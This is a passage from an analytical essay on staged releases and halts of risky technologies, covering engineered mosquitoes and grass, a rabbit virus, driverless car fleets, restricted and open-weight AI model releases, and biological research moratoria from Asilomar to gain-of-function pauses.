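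The federal permit expired in 2024. EPA (2026) stated in May 2026 that it had authorised no current releases, and did not link the expiry to any harm. In August 2025 EPA published a paper on assessing engineered mosquitoes, including ways to check that females' saliva contains no new proteins. It planned an expert review for that November, but in April 2026 it still said on its *FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel* page that it would reschedule the meeting.

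Rosen argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology has spent fifteen years in "regulatory limbo" in the United States while dengue has returned. The country reported almost 4,000 cases in 2024, up from an average of 830 a year over the previous decade. Adalja (2026) writes in *The Mosquito Man Was Right* that three Florida counties declared emergencies in late September 2026 over locally acquired dengue.

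Delay does harm if the mosquitoes work, but these figures do not measure that harm. Many American patients catch dengue abroad, where a release in Florida would not help them, and the main Oxitec trials counted mosquitoes rather than infections. A larger trial that measured disease would help settle the question.

### Engineered grass in Oregon

In 2002 Scotts, a lawn-care company working with Monsanto, planted creeping bentgrass near Madras, Oregon. The companies had engineered the grass to survive the herbicide glyphosate and hoped to sell it to golf courses. The fields covered about 160 hectares inside a control district of about 4,450 hectares, which separated them from other grass-seed farms. But bentgrass is hard to contain because it lives for years, its pollen travels on the wind, and its seeds are tiny.

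In 2003 Lidia Watrud and colleagues at EPA tested seedlings from unmodified plants around the district. Pollen from the engineered grass had fertilised specially placed test plants up to 21 kilometres away and wild plants up to 14 kilometres away, though most of the spread was within about 2 kilometres. A windstorm in August also scattered seed. Scotts tried to remove the escaped plants, but three years after the fields went out of production, researchers found that 62% of the 585 bentgrass plants they tested in the area were resistant.

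The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007. By 2010 resistant grass was also growing along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon, far from Madras, probably from other seed fields in Idaho. Scotts agreed not to sell the grass. Complete removal was no longer realistic by 2017, when the department stopped regulating the grass after concluding that it was unlikely to be a plant pest.

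The damage has been modest so far. Resistance helps the grass only where people spray glyphosate, and it mainly makes the plants harder to clear from canals and fields. A smaller planting would probably have released less pollen and seed, making an escape less likely. But once the grass could reproduce outside the district, the size of the original fields no longer limited how far it could spread.

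### A rabbit virus that left its island

The rabbit calicivirus, now usually called rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, was not engineered. It first appeared in China in 1984, and Australian scientists imported it in 1991 as a possible way to control wild rabbits, which damage pasture and native plants. They tested it on other species in a high-security laboratory and found no sign that it would make them ill. In March 1995 they began a trial in quarantined pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the South Australian coast, to study how the virus behaved outdoors.

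By October the virus had left the pens and reached the mainland, probably on flying insects. Within weeks it was killing rabbits more than 200 kilometres inland. A common estimate is that it killed 10 million rabbits in about two months. The government approved deliberate releases in 1996, when the virus was already widespread. New Zealand refused to import it in 1997, but within weeks farmers had smuggled it in.

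This case is relevant to engineered organisms because the size of the outbreak depended on the virus's ability to spread, not on whether people had altered its genes. The trial used only a few pens, but an escape from any of them could spread as widely as a full release. Many farmers welcomed the outbreak, and earlier laboratory tests had made harm to other animals less likely, but the virus escaped before the trial could inform the decision about releasing it.

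The US National Academies' *Phased Testing and Scientific Approaches to Reducing Potential Harms of Gene Drives* recommends islands for early field tests, and suggests traps or insecticide if researchers need to stop a trial. An island is a good barrier for mice but less reliable for anything that insects, wind or people can carry. Trapping works only if staff find escaped organisms before they spread too widely.

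### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

The sterile males that Target Malaria released in Bana in 2019 did not live as long or travel as far as unmodified males. The team did not intend the release to control malaria. Keele University's *First-ever release of genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes* called the release a step towards strains with better survival. Sterile males were a cautious choice for a first trial, but The World's *Burkina Faso is fighting malaria* (2019) explained the purpose of the work to the public by describing the gene drive that might follow.

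The next strain carried more risk because its males were fertile. They produced almost only sons, and because the strain had no gene drive, the modification should gradually disappear. According to Target Malaria, the national biosafety and environmental agencies authorised the release in July 2025, an ethics committee approved it, and the villages involved agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

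A week later, police raided the research institute that ran the project and sealed its laboratories. On 22 August the science ministry announced that it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reported that scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary and that a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

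The ministry's public statement gave no clear reasons for the halt, as Patinvoh (2025) noted in *Burkina*. Kupferschmidt reported that the government cited concerns about the research and a lack of public support, after a disinformation campaign. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) described the halt as part of wider pressure by the country's military rulers on non-governmental organisations. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

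*Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the halt also disrupted researchers' plans in Uganda. According to Think Global Health, Target Malaria was still working there in August 2026 with strains that have no gene drive, and had no releases planned. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Gene drive approaches for public health* lists the Burkina Faso institute and universities in Ghana and Mali as former partners.

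Work on other modified mosquitoes has continued in Africa. In October 2026 LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announced a three-year project to test whether the mosquitoes can reduce malaria transmission by targeting an invasive species. The project would begin to provide the evidence on transmission that is missing from trials that counted only insects.

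### Why releases stopped

Of the halts described here, the action against Scotts had the clearest basis in field evidence, although that evidence mainly showed escape rather than serious injury. A developer can respond to such evidence by improving the barriers, changing the organism or giving up the product. In 1984 a judge stopped ice-minus without evidence of harm because an assessment was missing, and the authorities could later supply one.

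In the Key Haven vote and the Burkina Faso halt, residents or authorities withheld their consent. More data from caged mosquitoes might have done little to change their minds. Neither case is evidence that the mosquitoes were dangerous, but such halts can still do as much harm as a false alarm.

The halt in Burkina Faso also prevented the country from learning much of what it could have from the release, because spraying the village killed mosquitoes whose survival and mating the team could have measured. The country had already taken on the risk of the release.

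Independent testing might make such a halt less likely. Think Global Health argues that developers should supply the mosquitoes and the safety data, while African-led groups run the trials and national authorities decide. People would then have less reason to see the trials as a foreign developer's project. But the proposal cannot protect a trial from a government that changes its mind for unrelated political reasons.

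The week between release and suspension matters particularly for gene drives. Burkina Faso's government could effectively withdraw its consent in August 2025 because the insects were few, were near one village and carried no drive. If the males had carried a drive that spreads from low numbers, spraying might have missed a few carriers, and those could have been enough for the drive to persist. Consent to such a release has to be secure beforehand, because withdrawing it later may have no practical effect.

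### What field releases have yet to test

In June 2026, the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research reported that nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the environment. Two months later, Think Global Health confirmed that no gene drive mosquitoes had been released in Africa. No later release is known as of early December 2026. The network expects it will be at least five more years before anyone proposes a field trial, which would mean 2031 at the earliest, but Target Malaria has said it hopes to conduct one by 2030.

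Releases without a drive can supply some of the numbers modellers need, such as how long males live outdoors and how well they compete for mates. The results from Juazeiro suggest these numbers may differ greatly from those in cages. But because the added gene disappears after such releases, the releases cannot show how quickly wild mosquitoes would evolve resistance to a drive, or what would happen after a drive had spread across a region for ten years.

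The rabbit virus is a closer guide to how barriers fail, but a poor guide to how fast a gene drive would spread. The virus passed between animals in days and crossed hundreds of kilometres in weeks. A gene drive in mosquitoes spreads only when they breed, and the researchers planning the first trials use a spread of 20 kilometres a year as an example. The slower spread would give authorities more time to notice a mistake, but they would still need a way to stop the gene drive.

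## Limited releases of AI systems

A driverless car's mistakes usually harm only the people near it, and its operator can take it off the road the same day. Because the harm is mostly local, as with Oxitec's mosquitoes, a company can find problems in a trial in one city before it expands to others. Language models vary much more in how easily they can be recalled. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall open weights after releasing them.

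### The case for deploying driverless cars early

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled 500 possible futures for American roads and found that introducing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run in every one. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the number of lives saved by 2070 falls to 580,000.

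The safety of the first cars explains very little of that difference. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done 1% of the driving that year, they would have prevented about 37 deaths. An early start saves so many lives in the model because the cars improve with driving and buyers take decades to switch. Waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths if developers could improve the cars just as quickly without widespread use, but Kalra and Groves thought this was implausible.

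Kalra also warned that one crash could cause a backlash that halted the whole industry, even if the cars were relatively safe. She thought the right time to start was probably when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has expanded city by city. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, it begins with closed courses and phased testing on public roads. It then offers rides without a human driver to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app. In Houston and Dallas, the waiting-list stage lasted about six months in 2026 and served roughly 250,000 riders in total.

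Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The company estimates that this meant 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and 1,026 for human drivers. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes the data and methods, so others can check them.

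Waymo explains on its safety page that the human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they are weak evidence about freeways, where the cars later had problems.

### Cruise's suspension

On 2 October 2023 an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard and stopped, but then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

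Cruise met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the company showed a video that ended at the first stop and did not mention the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video.

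The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information among its reasons. The crash had shown that the software could begin a routine manoeuvre with a person trapped under the car. Other Cruise cars might do the same, so the department also stopped driverless testing. It still allowed tests with a safety driver, which let Cruise work on the problem at lower risk.

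Cruise's cars had stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash. A regulator can't use one stage to decide on the next if the developer controls the evidence and leaves out the worst part. San Francisco had also asked another state regulator to set safety requirements before allowing driverless services to expand, according to the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

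General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The halt cost the company a lot of money but probably did much less harm to the public, since Waymo kept operating in San Francisco, where Cruise had also run robotaxis.

### Fixes that did not last

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into closed construction zones. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that in June the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles, all with the same fault. Freeway service resumed later in the year. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

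California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. By the end of the month it had recalled what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles and, as a temporary remedy, kept them off freeways. It issued another recall the same day because cars did not reliably stay stopped when police signalled them to.

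A software update meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights may also have failed. Waymo said it had finished the update in November 2025, but most of the incidents that regulators were examining a year later happened after that date, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

In both cases Waymo learned of a fault and changed its software, but the fault or a very similar one came back. A developer therefore needs to test a repair as carefully as it tested the original product. Suppose that before a repair, cars wrongly entered one in every 100 closed lanes they encountered. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 encounters without an error to show that the rate was no worse than before, and 3,000 to show that it had fallen to a tenth of that. The company could collect this record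 with supervised cars before resuming driverless service.

When California halted Waymo's passenger rides on freeways, surface-street rides continued, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but has given no date for a decision. Passengers lose some faster journeys in the meantime. A crash comparison based on surface streets can't show how many injuries the halt causes or prevents.

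### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Driverless cars usually run the same software, so they can all fail together. Suppose each of 4,488 cars breaks down once every 1,000 days. If the breakdowns are independent, four or five cars stop on an average day. If they come from a shared fault, there may be no breakdowns for years, and then all 4,488 cars stop at once. The average is the same, but a city can cope with five stranded cars a day much more easily than with thousands at once.

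On 31 March 2026 more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that some were on elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). There were some collisions but no reported injuries. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributed the vulnerability to such fleets' dependence on central computer systems.

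China then suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles and ordered local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. This was close to the backlash Kalra had feared, although it stopped expansion rather than existing services.

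Waymo had a different fleet-wide problem during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo directed its cars to pull over and later updated the whole fleet. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis had blocked others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars in the right order.

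The size of the fleet still limits how many passengers errors like these can strand. But the harm can grow faster than the fleet, because stalled cars get in each other's way and compete for the same remote staff. A small pilot may also miss the problem, since ten cars would probably not have overwhelmed Waymo's staff in the blackout.

Developers can test the shared system with simulated blackouts and lost connections before adding more cars. They can also send each software update to a few dozen cars first. Otherwise, an update may introduce a new fault in every car at once, even if the fleet was expanded in stages.

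### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's first well-known staged release was of GPT-2, a model that continued any passage of text it was given. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it published the weights of the model's four sizes separately, on dates quoted in *Staged release*.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---:|
| February | 124 million |
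| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In its final report, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

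Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI said the small gap between the top two made it more inclined to take the last step and release the largest version.

But the Cornell researchers could have run their test without the release of the smaller versions if OpenAI had shared text from all four sizes with them and kept all the weights private. The public releases did give evidence of how people would use the weaker models, though a lack of misuse was only modest reassurance about a stronger one. Much of the benefit of staging came from the extra time, which OpenAI used for contained tests.

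Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention and of making it harder for academics to study the model. The delay also became less useful as others caught up. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version of the largest model, three months before OpenAI released the original. In hindsight the delay looks like a mild false alarm, but it was short, and smaller versions of the model were available throughout.

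*Staged release* questioned whether gradual release added much when each new model was only slightly better than the last. It said staging would be superfluous if a developer tested well, resisted attempts to get round its safeguards and monitored use, but that no company seemed to do all of this very well. The post predicted that staging would become more important once small improvements could enable catastrophic misuse. It suggested at first withholding fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, and powerful supporting tools.

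### A head start for defenders

Anthropic believed in April 2026 that hacking ability had reached that point. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the restriction on the day it was announced.

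The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and in May reported these figures for flaws rated high or critical.

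| Step | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the 530 includes flaws that only the model had rated. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed across all severity levels.

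If the confirmation rate held, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, of which 75, or about 2%, were known to have been patched. Anthropic had probably missed some unannounced repairs, and it expected many more patches soon because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did better, with customers of a separate Anthropic product using a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

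The first stage therefore showed that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, so an extra month of head start helps only to the extent that people repair software during it. Patches can also help attackers, who may work out the flaw from the repair and use it against anyone who has not installed the update.

Anthropic changed the next stage in response. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) promised to shift support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. Only about 200 had access to Mythos Preview, so the delay still disadvantaged nearly all the others.

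In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Customers already had Fable 5 when the US government issued its order ten days later. Vetted defenders had had exclusive access to a model of this class for little more than two months, less than the usual 90 days for fixing a single flaw. After that, they kept an advantage only to the extent that Fable 5's safeguards against hacking worked.

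### Longer lists of trusted users

OpenAI objected to giving such models to very few partners. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month as Mythos Preview, it argued that criminals would use whatever models they could get and that powerful hacking tools would almost certainly become available worldwide. It wanted to equip defenders at every level first, including small hospitals and water companies, which would get help through security firms.

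OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has several tiers. Users who want more capable or less restricted models must prove who they are, make legal commitments, meet security standards and accept monitoring. If the company detects abuse, it can cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or remove access. OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, under restricted access in April 2026, and later opened access to Astra in phases.

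Giving more organisations access protects more people but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of misusing its access or letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. A developer running a large programme should therefore expect failures and plan to detect them quickly.

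Unauthorised people can gain access to a model even when its developer approves only a few users. In April 2026 news organisations reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A developer can end this kind of access once it finds out. Theft of the model's weights would be much worse, because the thieves could run the model without any monitoring.

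On 16 April 2026 OpenAI also limited initial access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to "qualified customers". *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that it did much better than OpenAI's public models at chemistry, biology and experimental design. OpenAI said that trusted access let it release more capable systems sooner, but Ostrovsky found it unclear why this model in particular needed the restriction.

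A head start is probably less useful in biology than in computer security. Software companies can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to people takes much longer. Restricting a biology model may still keep it away from some people who would misuse it, but a few months' delay gives everyone else little time to prepare. The restriction also leaves researchers outside the programme with weaker tools.

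### Publicity and power

Since GPT-2, some people have suspected that companies call a model "too dangerous to release" to promote it. The claim attracts attention, and outsiders cannot try the model to check it. Anthropic also withheld the details of most flaws until users could install patches, which is responsible but makes its claims harder to verify.

Outside evidence of danger was stronger for Mythos Preview than it had been for GPT-2. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks, and Mozilla's repairs went into a browser that anyone can inspect. Anthropic chose which results to highlight, so they may be better than the model's average results, but they are hard to explain as marketing alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Ostrovsky that he thought developers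 were restricting models because they were worried about the models' abilities. Developers with that worry may also enjoy the publicity.

The objection about power applies whatever the company's motives. When Anthropic or OpenAI chooses who gets access to a model, it decides whose software gets repaired first and which laboratories can use the best research tools. Large technology companies are well placed to qualify, and their smaller competitors may have to wait. Ostrovsky asked whether private companies should make these decisions at all. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address part of the objection without requiring a developer to give the model to everyone.

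### Open weights as the last stage

One commenter on *Staged release* argued that any staged release of a leading model should at least mean not publishing its weights immediately. Z.AI left the weights of GLM-5.3 until last. By the time a developer publishes a model's weights, the evidence has to cover uses the developer will never be able to monitor.

Supporters of open weights often reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. A model that gives instructions for making a poison adds little danger if the same instructions are in a library. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. They asked researchers to identify a specific threat, establish how large it already is and how well existing defences work, and then estimate what an open model would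 add. They found that many studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

Timing can limit marginal risk too. If an open model would allow 10 units of extra harm a month, and a competitor would publish an equally capable one in six months, releasing it now adds 60 units in total rather than 10 a month forever. Independent researchers also get to study the model six months sooner, and users can run it on their own computers six months sooner, without sending private data to a company.

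The argument is weaker if every developer uses it. Suppose ten companies in turn each publish a model 10% more dangerous than the best one already available. Each can say it has added little, but the last model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one they started from (1.1¹⁰). Using a fixed baseline avoids this problem, as OpenAI does for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. The six-month calculation also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate. If one misuse could start an epidemic, publishing six months early may mean that the epidemic starts before defences are ready.

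OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that someone would try to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, so they tried to do so first. They trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking challenges in a programming environment. The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially so.

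An irreversible release needs this kind of contained test, in which the developer tries to produce the worst version of the model before anyone outside can. The test cannot cover training methods that have not been invented yet, or what people will be able to do with much cheaper computing power in five years. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between the worst version it can build and the capability level it considers unacceptable. gpt-oss had some margin, since even o3 was below the High threshold, but a model that already matched Mythos Preview at hacking would have none.

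Restricting access to such a model may not prevent harm for long. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of that class between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. If an open model of that class appears, restricting the original will no longer prevent much harm, and protection will depend on how many flaws people have fixed by then.

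## Moratoria on biological research

Whole lines of biological research have sometimes stopped before anyone proposed releasing a product, either because biologists agreed to stop or because the US government withdrew funding. Each time, people feared that the effects of an error could spread from a single laboratory.

| Halt | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
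| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody formally | 7 months | Agreed containment rules |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Nobody | 1 year | The researchers' own decision |
| Altered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, 2014 | US funding agencies | 3 years | Case-by-case review |
| "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, 2025 | US funding agencies | Became a lasting funding ban in 2026 | |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody at first, then US funding agencies | Continuing | |

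### From the 1974 letter to the NIH guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues worried that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. Other researchers soon made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and in July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

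Nobody could punish a laboratory for ignoring the letter, but researchers are generally thought to have complied. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most relied on public money, and many leaders of the field had signed it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most hazardous ones. They also backed a proposal to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

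In June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Researchers could sometimes trade one for the other. To clone random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they needed either the strictest laboratory with the middle grade of weakened bacteria, or the next strictest laboratory with the weakest bacteria. The middle grade required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria preserve the added DNA outside laboratory conditions. A litre of culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so up to 10,000 might still have survived a spill, and the laboratory had to contain them.

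The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money. Local governments could go further. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. The council let the work resume in February 1977 after a panel of residents studied the question and recommended extra safeguards.

Researchers learned little about the danger during the seven-month pause, because they had stopped the experiments that could have measured it. Most of the evidence came later, under containment. NIH scientists gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected. Some useful tests did not need recombinant DNA. British researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* usually disappeared within days from the guts of volunteers who had swallowed it. A 1977 meeting of specialists concluded that researchers could not accidentally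 turn this strain into an epidemic germ, and NIH began relaxing its rules the following year.

### Whether Asilomar worked

Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless recombinant DNA experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. That record would look much the same if the danger had never existed, so it doesn't prove that the pause worked, though people often treat it as proof.

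The fear about tumour viruses in laboratory *E. coli* was mistaken, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it. But the letter also raised concerns about antibiotic resistance and toxins, which have lasted better. The guidelines still require NIH approval for experiments that would give a microbe resistance to a drug doctors need against it, unless the microbe is known to acquire that resistance naturally. The clean record is also weaker evidence that such experiments are safe, because the rules have kept them rare or well contained.

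In hindsight, the 1974 pause was partly a false alarm, but that does not make it a bad decision, because nobody at the time could say how likely an epidemic was. If an epidemic would have done 1,000 times as much harm as a seven-month delay, and the pause would have prevented it, the pause was worthwhile as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 0.1%.

The restrictions that followed are harder to defend, because some stayed in place after reassuring evidence had arrived. One rule slowed a route to making human insulin for little gain in safety. In September 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to borrow a maximum-security laboratory at Porton Down, the British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech had already made human insulin in bacteria using a synthetic gene, which the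 guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

Asilomar also left out deliberate misuse. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to make weapons using genetic engineering, which a voluntary agreement among scientists who publish their work could hardly have stopped.

Asilomar's clearest achievement was a set of rules that could be loosened or tightened as evidence came in. It also helped scientists avoid legislation; Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. Both results depended on the field being small, having a common funder, and having almost no products to sell, which matters when people cite Asilomar as a model for pausing AI.

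### The influenza pause

By 2012, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), but it did not spread easily from person to person. Influenza researchers had to decide what to do about the two experiments. The dispute over them made the term "gain-of-function research" widely known. It refers to work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

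Supporters argued that knowing which changes let a virus spread would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published results to make it. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details.

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 avian influenza more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted just over a year. It covered further experiments but not the existing results, which were published in two papers by June, after the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reversed its recommendation against publishing them in full. Once the papers were out, a halt could not stop the method from spreading.

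The ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air did not die, which was some reassurance. That finding, too, came from the experiments and not from the pause. Governments and researchers used the year mainly to discuss laboratory standards and funding rules. In January 2013 the researchers declared that the pause had served its purpose and that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules. Scientists with US funding had to wait a little longer for their rules.

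During the pause, a few laboratories lost about a year of follow-up research. No criteria were set for ending it, and the people who decided when to end it were those who most wanted to get back to work. They may have been right, but someone worried about an escape had little reason to trust their judgement.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency shipped a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the claim that good laboratories do not make serious mistakes.

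In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, and later exempted some of those projects.

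The government spent much of the next three years trying to weigh the risks against the benefits. Even at their closest, the published estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers who favoured a moratorium, put the chance of starting a pandemic at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Fouchier took into account the precautions in his own laboratory and arrived at less than one in 33 billion.

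A decision-maker who is unsure which estimate is right has to weight each by its probability of being right. If there is a 10% chance that the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is right, the risk of a pandemic is about one in 100,000 a year for each laboratory, however small Fouchier's figure is. If the pandemic killed 20 million people, that would mean 200 expected deaths a year for each laboratory. The research might still be justified if it led to much better vaccines, but its supporters would need to show that safer methods could not do the same.

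Better accident records would narrow the gap, but a three-year pause did not produce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single US repository collects these records and that some incidents are never reported outside the institution.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing proposals for research that could create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Reviewers could recommend funding, refusal or extra safeguards. Fouchier and Kawaoka got approval to resume some of their work only later, so for them the halt lasted well over four years. Critics complained that the reviews were largely secret and did not cover privately funded work, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*.

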